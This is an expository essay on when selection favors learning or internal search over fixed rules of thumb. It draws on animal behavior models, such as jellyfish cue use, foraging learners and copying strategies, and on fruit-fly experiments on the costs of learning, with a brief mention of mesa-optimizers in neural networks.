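# When selection favors general-purpose optimization over specialized rules of thumb

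## What is the difference between a rule of thumb and general-purpose optimization?

Animals, people and computer programs make decisions, at least in the sense that they do one thing when they could have done another. Some decisions come from a rule of thumb, or heuristic, which is a simple decision rule that uses little information and works in the situations that shaped it. Others come from generating several possible actions, estimating where each would lead and taking the best. General-purpose optimization is a single procedure of this second kind that can handle many kinds of problems, including new ones.

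A selection process can produce either kind of decision-maker without a designer choosing it on purpose. The process keeps some behavioral designs and discards others, and those that survive then act on their own. In natural selection, the test is fitness, an organism's success in surviving and reproducing. When a neural network (a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical settings) is trained, an algorithm repeatedly changes the settings so that the network scores better on its training tasks.

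### Why good behavior does not reveal its mechanism

An organism's niche is its role, such as a leopard's as a solitary hunter, together with the surroundings in which it plays that role. Staddon's *Adaptive Behavior and Learning* calls the niche "a filter not a creator". Animals that do the wrong thing die or fail to breed, but the niche does not supply the right behavior. Selection therefore acts on behavior, and only indirectly on the mechanisms that produce it. If two animals act alike in every situation they meet, and their mechanisms need the same resources to run, selection does not favor either animal, even if one follows a reflex and the other thinks.

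Behavior can look optimal when nothing inside the animal is optimizing. A cricketer running for a high ball arrives where it comes down, as if she had computed its path. Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, cites McLeod and Dienes (1996), who described a method that takes much less computation. The fielder attends only to the tangent of the angle at which she looks up at the ball, and runs so that this tangent changes at a constant rate.

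The simplest case, without air resistance, shows why the cue is informative. The ball travels horizontally at a constant speed *v* and lands after *T* seconds. At time *t*, its height is (*g*/2) × *t* × (*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is *v* × (*T* − *t*). For a fielder already standing at that point, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation is height divided by distance, or *gt*/(2*v*), which grows at a steady rate. The tangent grows increasingly fast if the ball is going to pass over her head, and its growth slows if the ball is going to drop short. The fielder can therefore correct her run from this cue alone, without knowing *v*, *T* or the landing point.

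Seth also borrows an example from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who worked on decision-making. Simon imagined an ant crossing a beach with a single rule: go right if there is a clump of sand to the left, and left if there is one to the right. The clumps make the ant's path intricate, and an observer too far away to see them would find it baffling.

A heuristic may owe its quality to earlier search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay on whether neural networks search internally, compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. She has no time to examine lines of play, so she relies on heuristics that years of slower calculation helped form. Her moves resemble the output of a search, but she is not searching when she makes them.

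### Three separate contrasts

Instinctive versus learned, narrow versus general, and unthinking versus reasoning are three distinctions that can vary independently. Writers on intelligence often merge them, treating "instinctive, narrow and unthinking" as one category and "learned, general and reasoning" as another.

One contrast is between fixed and learned responses. Inheritance or training sets a fixed rule, and the individual's experience does not change it. Learning is a change in behavior that comes from the individual's own experience, during its life or, for a trained network, during one episode. Staddon treats the difference as a spectrum and prefers the term canalization, the degree to which a trait develops regardless of any particular experience. Most reflexes are strongly canalized, while competence in English is not canalized at all. Competence in some language or other falls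 in between, because a normal infant can develop it in almost any linguistic surroundings. In Nicaragua, pupils at a school for the deaf that taught only lip-reading developed a highly structured sign language on their own.

The contrast between domain-specific and domain-general concerns range. A domain-specific mechanism suits one kind of problem, and a domain-general mechanism is usable on many.

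In a direct response, the situation triggers the act, however complex the process in between. In an internal search, the system generates several candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and chooses the best before acting. It needs a standard to evaluate them against, and if that standard is an internal representation of an outcome, it is an explicit goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in a passage quoted in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, similarly defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible plans according to an objective function (a formula that scores them). It calls a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer.

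Search is easy to confuse with learning by trial and error because both generate options and test them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a hierarchy of creatures that distinguishes the two. "Darwinian" creatures adapt only across generations, "Skinnerian" creatures try actions and repeat the ones that work, and "Popperian" creatures test actions internally and reject the bad ones before performing them. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, revises this scheme and argues that Dennett sometimes defined Popperian creatures too broadly, by including any animal that uses information to filter its first attempts. Simple association would meet that definition. Godfrey-Smith's stricter definition requires something inside the animal that assesses consequences.

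Godfrey-Smith illustrates the steps with a windblown tree. The wind moves a branch and fruit falls. An animal that learns associations will expect fruit the next time it feels wind. An animal that learns by trial and error may shake a branch by accident, get fruit, and keep doing it. A third animal could see the fruit fall and work out that it can move the branch itself, though it has never done so. That last step takes causal reasoning. Godfrey-Smith thinks causal reasoning leads naturally to internal search, but he leaves open whether an animal could have one without the other. In 2014, Alex Taylor and colleagues tested for causal reasoning with a puzzle box that offered a similar opportunity. Two-year-old children worked out the new action. New Caledonian crows, though famously capable, only repeated actions that had already brought them food. Godfrey-Smith takes people to be Popperian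 creatures and thinks it is unsettled whether any other animal is.

### Five decision-makers

| Decision-maker | Origin of the response | Range | Before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth near a lamp | Fixed | Specific | Direct response |
| Jellyfish that flees on one touch cue | Fixed | Specific | Direct response |
| Associative learner | Learned | General | Direct response |
| Bird that learns only its own species' song | Learned | Specific | Direct response |
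| Chess program that searches | Fixed | Specific | Search with an explicit goal |

Moths circling a lamp are the standard example of a simple rule gone wrong, though the usual account of the rule is mistaken. In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) filmed insects around lamps in the field and tracked moths and dragonflies with motion capture in an enclosure. The insects turned their backs to the light and flew at right angles to it instead of steering toward it, which sent them into orbits, stalls and upside-down dives. Under an open sky the same response keeps an insect level, because the brightest region has been overhead throughout the history of insect flight. When the researchers imitated the sky by bouncing ultraviolet light off a sheet stretched above the insects, flight became normal again. When they lit small insects from below, all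 except fruit flies tipped over and crashed. A simulated insect that followed only the back-to-the-light rule reproduced the odd flight paths. The researchers consider this explanation the most plausible one, but not proven.

A rule that makes a choice from one cue is just as simple. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths model the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*, which escapes predators by swimming rapidly. The model jellyfish flees if a touch is stronger than an inherited threshold, and otherwise stays.

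An associative learner picks up correlations between events, as Pavlov's dogs did with the bell and the food. Godfrey-Smith describes a simple mechanism for this. Suppose nerve cells A and B both connect to cell C, and at first only A can make C fire. If B is regularly active when A sets off C, the link from B to C strengthens until B can make C fire alone. The nematode worm *C. elegans* manages this kind of learning with 302 nerve cells, and one study reports it in an anemone. The mechanism is general, since it can link a sound to food or a smell to danger, but it doesn't search by proposing actions and comparing their outcomes. Its generality also has limits. Staddon notes that psychologists once looked for general laws of learning, but that the project became untenable after the discovery of kinds of learning specific to certain species or situations.

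Songbirds show how narrow learning can be. Male chaffinches and white-crowned sparrows develop adult song if they hear a model song at the critical time in their first year, and Staddon reports that the result depends on both the model and the species. In the limiting case, a bird could learn only its own species' song. Its behavior would depend heavily on experience, but that experience would be of no use for anything else.

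Staddon divides a chess program into one part that generates potential moves and another that evaluates them against a set of criteria. This is search in the full sense, with a goal, but a program that only plays chess is not a general-purpose optimizer because it cannot handle other problems, such as choosing a meal or finding its way home. It need not learn either, since its programmer can fix the search method in advance. The associative learner can handle a wider range of problems, but it does not search.

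### Variability, novelty and two kinds of cost

The moth's trouble with lamps also shows that "a changing environment" is too loose a phrase, because it covers both variability and novelty. Variability means that conditions move among states that past selection has already covered. Night skies vary in this way, and the moth's rule copes with them. A novelty is a state outside the range in which selection shaped the rule, such as a lamp at head height.

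Desmond, in *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity*, similarly distinguishes traits selected for by well-defined patterns of variation from traits that help organisms exploit new patterns. He warns that an explanation has to name the pattern, because every environment is heterogeneous and heterogeneity by itself explains little. Even a "mountain habitat" is shorthand for changing altitude, vegetation, prey and competitors.

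Natural selection can only favor what has repeatedly been useful, so it is unclear how it could produce a mechanism for situations that have never occurred. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, credits this paradox to the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. He answers that the mechanism is adapted to abstract relations that recur across situations, even when the situations themselves are new. On this view, a new problem can be solved to the extent that it shares these relations with earlier problems.

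Flexibility also has two kinds of cost, which arise at different times. A constitutive cost comes from having a capacity to learn or think, whether or not the animal uses it. Sense organs are a clear example, and Turner and colleagues cite a figure of 8% for the share of a blowfly's energy that goes to its retina. Staddon adds delayed breeding, because an animal that relies on past experience must first acquire it. An operating cost arises each time the capacity is used, such as the bad outcomes of trial-and-error learning or the computation and time a chess program spends searching. An animal can avoid an operating cost by falling back on habit, but it bears the constitutive cost even if it never needs to be flexible.

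### The environmental complexity thesis

The general idea behind much of this work is the environmental complexity thesis, which Godfrey-Smith (1996) proposes in *Naturalism and teleology*, the first chapter of his book on the place of mind in nature. The thesis is that the function of cognition is to help an agent cope with the complexity of its environment.

Seth uses the rest of the book to define each noun in the thesis. The function of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait is there, usually through selection. Complexity means variability, or having many different states. Cognition covers perception, memory, internal representation and decision-making, though Seth finds the usage slippery. The thesis treats complexity as necessary but not sufficient for cognition. Two further conditions must hold for cognition to be useful: something that matters to the organism must vary,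 and it must have a stable relation to something the organism can observe. For example, if predators come and go, a jellyfish benefits from responding to touch only if touch is a fairly reliable sign of predators.

The alternative to responding is to do the same thing always. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Adaptive plasticity*, therefore asks when an organism with imperfect information should act on it and when it should ignore it. Turner and colleagues give a precise version. Their rival to the touch-sensitive jellyfish has no sensor and swims hard all the time, which protects it and wastes energy. Let *p* be the chance that a predator is present, *F* the rate of false alarms when there is none, and *M* the rate at which the jellyfish misses a real one. Using the cue wins when

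(cost of needless flight) × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*) − (cost of a missed predator) × *p* × *M* > cost of the sensor.

The first term is what the jellyfish saves by correctly staying put, and the second is what it loses by staying put at the wrong time. The loss from having the sensor is constitutive, meaning that the jellyfish incurs it however its decisions turn out.

Suppose a predator is present one time in ten, needless flight reduces a jellyfish's fitness by 1 unit, and a missed predator reduces it by 20. With a sensor that gives 30% false alarms and 10% misses, the left side is 0.63 − 0.20 = 0.43, so the cue is worth having if the sensor itself reduces fitness by less than that. If the sensor is half as discriminating and false alarms stay at 30%, misses rise to about 35% and the left side falls to −0.07. The jellyfish would then do better to ignore the cue, even if the sensor itself didn't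 reduce fitness at all. But if a lower threshold makes the jellyfish flee on half of the occasions when no predator is there, misses drop to about 18% and the left side is positive again, at roughly 0.08.

Turner and colleagues define complexity as the ratio of the two stakes: (loss from needless flight) × (1 − *p*) divided by (loss from a missed predator) × *p*, where *p* is the probability that a predator is present. In the example, the ratio is 0.45. When it is near 1, both errors matter about equally, and many combinations of sensor and threshold do better than always taking the same action. As it falls, fleeing is increasingly the safer choice. Cue use can still evolve in a moderately regular environment, but only with a suitable bias.

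That model consists of only a sensor and an inherited threshold. The jellyfish does not learn or plan, yet its behavior meets the thesis's description of dealing with complexity. Seth's main criticism is that selection for complex behavior does not imply a complex mechanism, as Simon's ant shows. He therefore rejects the argument, which he finds in a 1999 discussion by Shapiro, that a complex enough environment is evidence of psychological machinery. The thesis gives a reason to respond to the world, but whether a fixed response is enough or an animal gains by learning a new one depends on how the world changes and how quickly.

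## How much change, and of what kind, makes learning worth its cost?

An animal would gain nothing by learning if its environment never changed and it inherited the right response, or if its environment changed at random from moment to moment, so that its past carried no information about its future. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, describe this "absolute fixity argument" as the usual starting point for theories of learning, and note that it assumes learning has some disadvantage.

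Animals generally need some learning even where their surroundings stay the same, according to Bullinaria (2018) in *Evolution of Learning Strategies in Changing Environments*. One reason is that most animals grow after birth, so behavior that suits an adult often does not suit a newborn.

Whether change favors learning depends partly on when it happens in relation to the animal's life. The argument suggests that a moderate amount of change, between the extremes, favors learning, but this is too vague to be useful because two environments can change equally often and still differ in whether an animal can learn anything from them.

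### Persistence between generations and within them

The behavioral ecologist David Stephens made this distinction precise in a model that he published in the journal *Behavioral Ecology* in 1991. The model has three ingredients:

- **Between-generation persistence** is the degree to which offspring face the same conditions as their parents.
- **Within-generation persistence** is the degree to which conditions at one point in an animal's life continue to the next.
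- **Payoffs** are what the animal gains when its behavior matches the conditions and what it forgoes when it doesn't.

If conditions are stable both within a life and across generations, a fixed rule does well, because selection has many generations to produce the right response and that response stays right. If conditions are unstable on both timescales, experience is a poor guide, and an animal does best with whichever fixed response is better on average. Learning has its clearest advantage when conditions differ between generations but persist within each life, because the animal cannot inherit the right response but can learn it early and use it for the rest of its life. The payoffs determine whether that advantage outweighs the drawbacks of learning.

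In Stephens's model, change between generations or within a lifetime can favor learning, provided that each state lasts long enough within an animal's life for it to exploit what it has learned. Dunlap and Stephens later tested related predictions on fruit flies.

### Two foods and ten choices

Suppose an animal makes ten choices in its life between foods A and B. One food is good and worth 1, and the other is worth 0. A is the good food with probability *p*, so an animal with the fixed rule "eat A" gets 10*p* on average.

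A learner starts with A, repeats its choice after a success and switches after a failure. Suppose first that the good food stays the same for life. If that food is A, the learner earns 10. If it is B, the learner misses one meal and earns 9. Its average is 10*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 + *p*, minus the cost *c* of being able to learn. The missed first meal is an operating cost and is already in the total, so *c* covers only the constitutive cost. The learner beats the fixed rule when

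9(1 − *p*) > *c*.

At *p* = 0.6, the learner earns 9.6 − *c* and the fixed rule earns 6.

Now suppose that the good food is drawn at random before every choice, still with a probability of 0.6 for A. The fixed rule again earns 6. After its first choice, the learner always eats whichever food was good last time, so it succeeds only when two successive draws match. The chance of that is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the learner earns 0.6 + 9 × 0.52 = 5.28, minus *c*. This is less than the fixed rule earns, even if *c* is zero. A is good for 60% of choices in both environments, which differ only in how those choices are grouped.

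The cases in between follow the same logic. Let *w* be the chance that the current good food carries over to the next choice, with a fresh draw otherwise. In a life of *n* choices, the learner's advantage before subtracting *c* is

(*n* − 1) × (1 − *p*) × [1 − 2*p*(1 − *w*)].

At *p* = 0.6, this gives the following values.

| Choices in a life | Fresh draw every time (*w* = 0) | Carries over half the time (*w* = 0.5) | Same for life (*w* = 1) |
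|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.24 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| 10 | −0.72 | 1.44 | 3.60 |

If *c* is 1, an animal with ten choices should learn in both of the more persistent environments, one with four choices should learn only if the good food lasts for life, and one with two choices should never learn. A short life hurts the learner because it loses just as much to its early mistake and its nervous system but has fewer meals in which to make up the loss. Lange and Sprekeler found that lifetime had a similar effect in artificial neural networks.

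Persistence between generations affects *p*, which here is the chance that the current inherited rule is correct. If the good food changed only once in a thousand generations, selection would have time to replace "eat A" with "eat B". The inherited rule would then be right for most animals, and *p* would be close to 1. At *p* = 0.95, a learner with ten choices gains only 0.45 when the same food stays good for life.

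The example also shows how change within a lifetime can favor learning even when generations do not differ on average. Suppose A is the good food when every animal's life begins, and B permanently replaces it after one to nine meals, with each number equally likely. "Eat A" earns 5 on average. A learner chooses wrongly only at the first meal after the change and earns 9 − *c*. A fixed timetable, "eat A five times and then B", earns about 7.8 on average. But if the change always comes after the fifth meal, the timetable earns the full 10 and beats the learner. An animal does not need to learn about a change within its lifetime if the change follows a schedule it can inherit.

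Conditions can also be regular without being persistent. If the good food strictly alternates, the learner described above always eats the food that was good last time and is wrong at every meal after the first. The rule "Eat A" would earn 5. An animal that represented the alternation could eat correctly from its second meal onward. Bergman and Feldman's approach goes beyond counting how often conditions change, because it treats learning as building a representation of the environment that lets the individual predict future states. On that view, learning needs both some regularity in the signals an animal receives and an animal able to capture it, so the same sequence can be predictable to one species and noise to another.

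### How quickly should a learner change its mind?

So far, choosing the good food has always brought a reward. Real food sources sometimes fail by chance, so a failure can mean either bad luck or that a different behavior now leads to food. *Risk-sensitive learning is a winning strategy for leading an urban invasion* includes an evolutionary model of learning in grackles with a separate parameter for each possibility. Each simulated bird makes 1,000 choices between two options. One parameter is the chance that the behavior that leads to food changes from one choice to the next, and the other is the chance that the right behavior fails to produce food on a given day.

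In the two-food example, suppose the good food stays the same for life but gives a reward only eight times in ten. The learner switches away from it after every unrewarded meal, so it earns about 6.5 before subtracting the cost of learning. It would earn about 7.7 if it lost the same fraction of its income but never switched by mistake. The fixed rule earns 4.8, so learning is still better, but the learner would earn more if it based its choices on more than its last meal.

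A longer memory averages out bad luck but also retains outdated information. In a simplified calculation where an animal averages its last *T* observations, the error from chance shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*. If conditions drift at random, the error from outdated information grows in proportion to *T* times the rate of drift. The total error is smallest when *T* is inversely proportional to the square root of the drift rate. Eddie Lee, David Krakauer and Jessica Flack derived a square-root law of this kind in *Constructing stability* (2024), which the Santa Fe Institute summarizes. If the environment changes a hundred times as fast, the best learning rate is only ten times as high. They also found that the costs of learning exceed metabolic costs in small, short-lived animals, while the reverse is true in larger, longer-lived ones.

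### Efficient learning can be useless learning

A learner can be very good at finding the right answer and still gain little from learning, if a fixed rule would have done almost as well. If A is the good food for 99 lives in 100 and stays good for life, the learner in the example earns 9.99 out of 10, only 0.09 more than the fixed rule. At *p* = 0.6, it learns less perfectly, but its advantage over the fixed rule is forty times as large.

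Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, explored this difference between efficiency and value with simulated foragers. Food comes in patches that run down as the forager eats, and the forager must decide when to leave for another patch. It leaves when the time needed to gather one unit of food exceeds a threshold. One type inherits a constant threshold, which the researchers set to the best value for each environment. The learner starts with an inherited threshold but updates it after each patch:

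new threshold = (1 − *g*) × old threshold + *g* × average time per unit of food in the last patch, including travel.

The factor *g* sets how much weight recent experience gets, and the researchers optimized it too. For each combination of conditions, they simulated 2,000 foragers of each type over a season of 4,000 time steps. The learner's disadvantages came from the foraging itself, such as time spent traveling to sample patches instead of eating, and the researchers added no fixed penalty for the ability to learn.

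Learning was most efficient when food arrived steadily, patches were alike and conditions hardly changed. But when conditions stayed the same all season, the learner had no advantage over the constant threshold, because the inherited value was already right. Learning generally became more valuable as seasonal change sped up, even though each estimate of the habitat went out of date sooner. That an animal learns something easily is therefore weak evidence that selection strongly favored learning it. Faster change also favored a larger *g*, meaning a shorter memory, while unlucky spells and differences between patches favored a longer one.

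The direction of change mattered as well as its rate. Learners did well when food became more plentiful during the season, because they could explore while there was little to lose and use what they had learned later, when there was more food. When food declined, early exploration used up the best part of the season, and a constant threshold did better than learning.

Two simplifications in these simulations bias the estimated value of learning in opposite directions. The seasonal trend is the same in every generation, so a forager with an inherited timetable could in principle follow it without learning, but the fixed-rule competitor has only one threshold for the whole season, which makes learning look better than it should. The researchers also assumed that conditions did not change between years and that fixed rules had time to become perfectly adapted, so they regard their estimates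 of the value of learning as conservative.

### More situations than an animal can inherit answers to

Much of the theory after Stephens treated change between generations as a requirement for learning. Dridi and Lehmann (2016), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, argue that learning can evolve without it, and that earlier models missed this because the learner's rival could perform only one inherited action. Real animals inherit many responses, such as fleeing from predators and eating what tastes good, each triggered by its own stimulus. A model of how learning first evolved should therefore start with an animal that already has such a repertoire.

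In one model, an animal can store a limited number of links between a stimulus and an action. It inherits some links and can fill the remaining slots by learning. Inherited responses are always correct. Learned responses are better than guessing but may be worse than inherited ones, and the animal forgets them if it does not meet the stimulus again soon enough. Stimuli arrive in blocks, as when an animal meets one set of foods and predators at one site and another set elsewhere. The full set of stimuli is the same in every generation.

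Suppose that every slot holds an inherited response. A mutant that gives up one of these slots for learning will spread if

Selection favors learning when the product of three quantities exceeds the gain from an inherited response over a guess. These quantities are the chance of meeting the same stimulus twice in a row, the number of stimuli with no inherited response, and the gain from a learned response over a guess.

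This example uses values from Dridi and Lehmann's calculations. An animal has 20 slots, and a correct inherited response is worth 10, a learned response 5.5 and a guess 1. Each block contains 20 stimuli, with a 5% chance of a new block at each step. With 40 stimuli in the environment, the left side is about 4.6 and the right side is 9, so learning doesn't spread. With 400 stimuli, the left side rises to about 82. Learning now spreads because a flexible slot can be used for whichever stimulus is currently common, while an inherited slot is useful for only one of the 400.

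This result depends on the blocks. If all 400 stimuli belong to a single block, the animal rarely meets the same one twice in a row, so the left side falls to about 4.3 and learning fails again. Learning does best when the environment is complex but the animal faces only a small part of it at a time. Dridi and Lehmann measure complexity by the number of stimuli that matter to the animal, whereas Turner and colleagues measure it by the balance between two kinds of error.

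Dridi and Lehmann's result challenges the claim that learning evolves only when the environment changes between generations, but it supports Stephens's view that learning needs regularity within a lifetime. The result depends on inherited and learned responses competing for the same limited resources. An animal that could inherit extra responses using few of those resources would gain less from learning. The model also predicts that a very efficient learner should sometimes inherit no responses, which arguably no animal does. Dridi and Lehmann infer that something prevents learning from becoming that efficient in nature.

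### Copying as cheaper information

Individual learning can take time, go wrong or be fatal, and copying an animal that has already learned is one way to avoid these problems. In 1988 Alan Rogers asked what happens when copiers compete with animals that learn for themselves. *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments* (Aoki and Feldman, 2014) reviews his model and gives a version in which every environmental change brings a state that no animal has met before.

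An individual learner always acquires the right behavior but pays a cost *c*, so its fitness is 1 − *c*. A copier imitates a random member of the previous generation for free. Its fitness is 1 if the copied behavior is still right and 1 − *s* if it is not. The environment changes between generations with probability *e*. Behind every copier is a chain of earlier copiers that ends in someone who learned directly, and the information is right only if nothing has changed since. The chains grow longer as the share *q* of copiers rises, and adding up all the possible lengths gives

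copier's fitness = 1 − *s* × *e* / [1 − *q*(1 − *e*)].

Suppose *c* = 0.1, *s* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.05. The first copiers have a fitness of 0.975, compared with 0.9 for individual learners, so copying spreads. As copying becomes more common, fewer animals collect new information and more of what copiers acquire is out of date. The two types have equal fitness when copiers make up about 79% of the population. If *e* exceeds 0.2, copying cannot start to spread.

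At the balance point, everyone's fitness is 0.9, the same as before copying appeared. Biologists call this Rogers' paradox because culture seems so useful to humans. Aoki and Feldman trace it partly to the assumption that each animal either always copies or always learns alone. The paradox does not appear in the models they review where one individual can mix the two methods. It can also disappear when the environment alternates between two states, because outdated behavior then becomes correct again.

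Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, consider a copier that looks for a skilled model and learns for itself if it finds none. The capacity to copy reduces fitness even when unused, but selection can favor it when copying is easier or more reliable than learning alone. Its benefit depends on how many others already have it. Suppose a lone learner has a 5% chance of acquiring a skill, the environment changes once in 100 generations, and each copier observes one individual. When copiers are rare, almost nobody has a skill worth copying. When they are common, the skill has spread over generations, and by Boyd and Richerson's formulas the capacity is about 17 times as beneficial. Its benefit could therefore be many times the fitness lost in a population that already has it, yet too small for it to spread when it first appears.

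Individual learning can face a similar obstacle. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated animals lose foraging time while they learn. If they start with random networks, learning brings no benefit at first, so the learning period can shrink toward zero before the networks evolve to make use of it. The simulations therefore fixed the number of learning episodes at 20 for the first 10,000 generations. When that number was then allowed to evolve, learning persisted under a wide range of conditions. Selection may therefore fail to produce learning from some starting points even where learning would be beneficial.

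Together, the models suggest that the strategy selection favors depends on how fast conditions change. When change is slow compared with a generation, inherited responses can keep up, unless there are too many situations to inherit answers for. Somewhat faster change favors copying others. Even faster change makes copied information out of date, which favors learning for oneself. When conditions don't persist even within a lifetime, a fixed rule does best again. The boundaries are hard to place in nature, partly because theorists use "change" to mean different things, as *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) found when it compared the models.

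### Learning from experience is not yet search

All of these models compare learners with animals that follow fixed rules or learn in other ways, but none compares them with animals that search internally. The learner in the two-food example follows an inherited instruction to repeat what worked and switch after a failure. Eliassen and colleagues' forager adjusts one number by an inherited formula. In the models that Aoki and Feldman review, genes determine the learning strategy, and experience cannot change it.

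Bergman and Feldman's predictive learner comes closer to search, because an animal needs some way to predict outcomes before it can evaluate a plan. But an animal could also predict without searching, for example by anticipating the next good food and simply eating it. To find out when search is worth having, a model would need a third competitor, alongside the fixed rule and the learner, that spends resources generating and evaluating alternatives. Without that competitor, a model can show that an environment favors learning over a fixed rule, but not that it favors reasoning or planning over learned habits.

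## What did fruit flies lose when they evolved to learn better?

The models of learning subtract a penalty, *c*, from what a learner gains, but theorists choose its size and rarely specify what the animal gives up. Comparing living species helps only so much because, as Dunlap and colleagues point out, the comparisons rest on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable. Fruit flies allow a more direct test because a generation of *Drosophila melanogaster* can take as little as two weeks. Biologists can therefore select for good learning over dozens of generations and then check what else has changed.

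### Breeding flies that remember a bitter taste

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, began with the descendants of 2,000 flies from Basel. They kept eight experimental populations and eight controls. In each generation, 150 adults from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes of jelly where the females could lay eggs, one made from orange juice and one from pineapple juice.

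For the first three hours, one jelly in each experimental cage also contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies but has no smell. The researchers then put in fresh dishes without quinine, and replaced those three hours later. They bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid during the last three hours on the flavor that had never been bitter. A female that had learned to associate pineapple with bitterness, and still avoided it hours later, therefore laid more of her eggs on the other flavor, where they could be used for breeding.

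The bitter flavor was pineapple in odd-numbered generations and orange in even-numbered ones, so selection could not steadily favor an inherited taste for either fruit. All the larvae grew up on the same cornmeal food, which ruled out preferences acquired from their diet. The control populations had the same dishes and alternating choice of eggs, but without quinine they could not learn which flavor's eggs would be chosen.

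Breeders usually score animals on a trait and keep the best, even if those animals are worse in other ways. In this experiment, a fly could also succeed by laying more eggs on both jellies, so a better memory could spread only if its benefits in the cage outweighed its drawbacks there, such as reduced egg-laying.

The flies' learning did improve. At the start, quinine in the first period had no detectable effect on where flies laid their eggs later. From about generation 15, the experimental flies consistently laid a larger share of their eggs on the correct flavor than the controls did, and most of the change came within the first 20 generations. At generation 27, an insecticide accident destroyed one experimental and one control population and shrank several others, one of them to about 20 adults. Progress was slower after selection resumed, probably because the populations had lost genetic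 variation. The published data cover 51 generations. In the doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery (2003) estimates that by generation 23 better learning already gave flies a 15% fitness advantage under the rules of the experiment.

Further tests showed that the experimental flies learned faster and forgot more slowly than the controls. To measure learning speed, the researchers shut flies in vials with a bitter jelly for one or more 45-minute sessions. The experimental flies changed their preference after one session, while the controls needed three to five. After seven sessions, the two groups performed equally well. To measure memory, the researchers gave both groups five sessions and tested them after a delay. The experimental flies still avoided the bitter flavor after three hours, but the controls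 showed no detectable effect of the training after two.

Sharper senses do not seem to explain the improvement. Flies laid less than 2% of their eggs on bitter jelly in the first generation, and this did not change. Untrained flies from both groups had the same preference for orange over pineapple, and both groups responded the same way when the researchers diluted the juice.

### Costs of having the ability

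Mery and Kawecki next looked for a constitutive cost, a disadvantage that a fly has even if it never learns anything. They tested larvae, which in nature often hatch in large numbers on small, short-lived patches of food. At generation 37, they took five of the selected populations, which they called High-learning lines, and five controls, which they called Low-learning lines. They could not tell the two kinds of fly apart in a shared vial, so they made each line compete with a laboratory strain that has white eyes instead of red. Each vial held ten eggs from the line and ten from the white-eyed strain.

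With 125 mg of yeast in the vial, about 70% of the larvae survived to adulthood, and the High-learning lines competed as well as the Low-learning lines. With 50 mg or 25 mg, the High-learning lines made up a significantly smaller share of the survivors than the Low-learning lines did. With 25 mg, they did no better than the white-eyed strain, even though the white-eye mutation is a handicap. Mery calls this the first experimental evidence of such a trade-off.

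Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from populations selected for learning also lived 15% less long on average than unselected controls and laid slightly fewer eggs late in life. But selection for learning had no effect on survival from egg to adult, speed of development or resistance to drying out.

The researchers then tested the trade-off in reverse, using populations that had evolved longer lives under a different selection regime. In a standard odor-learning test, young flies from these populations learned almost 40% less well than their controls, but the difference disappeared with age.

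Adapting to bad food had a similar effect on learning. Kolss and Kawecki (2008), in *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress*, raised larvae on a medium with a quarter of the usual sugar, yeast and cornmeal. Usually 20–40% of the eggs produced adults within 14 days, and only those flies could breed. They selected 12 populations this way in every other generation and left another 12 on normal food. After 14 rounds of selection, the selected populations survived better and developed faster on the poor medium, but produced smaller adults.

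After 17 or 18 rounds, the researchers trained flies from all 24 populations to associate one of two odors with violent shaking, then gave them a choice between the odors three hours later. The learning score was the share of flies that chose octanol, one of the odors, when the other odor had been paired with shaking, minus the share that chose octanol when it had been paired with shaking itself. A score of 0 means no learning and 1 is the maximum. Populations adapted to poor food scored about 0.15 and the others about 0.22, a loss of roughly 30%. The flies came from lines that had gone two generations without selection, so an inherited change is a better explanation than hunger in early life. They could also smell the odors, since they avoided both at least as strongly as the other flies did.

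### Costs of using it

An operating cost of learning should appear when flies with the same genes differ only in how much they have to learn. Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested for this in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* by splitting each of five High-learning and five Low-learning lines between two cages. In one cage, quinine made pineapple bitter for three hours on the first day and orange bitter for three hours on the second, and this two-day cycle ran 12 times. The other cage followed the same schedule without quinine. All the flies had only plain agar with a little yeast overnight, because trade-offs are easier to detect when food is short.

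For the first 12 days, training had little effect on how many eggs the flies laid. After that, the High-learning flies in the training cages laid progressively fewer eggs than their untrained relatives. The Low-learning flies encountered just as much quinine but showed no such decline, so the bitter taste alone cannot explain it. About 70% of the flies in each cage survived the 24 days, regardless of treatment.

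Energy use is one possible reason, but the flies also had to keep reversing what they had learned. By the end, each had been given a dozen lessons against pineapple and a dozen against orange. Mery and Kawecki suggest that these conflicting memories may have interfered with each other and made it harder for the flies to decide where to lay eggs. The learning scores fit this idea, since they rose until about the sixth cycle and then fell. Flies of the same age without the repeated training showed no such fall, so aging was not the cause. If interference is the explanation, the harm comes from frequent reversals and would be smaller for an animal that learns something once and keeps using it. Mery infers that changes within a lifetime can be too frequent for learning to be worthwhile, as in the theoretical models.

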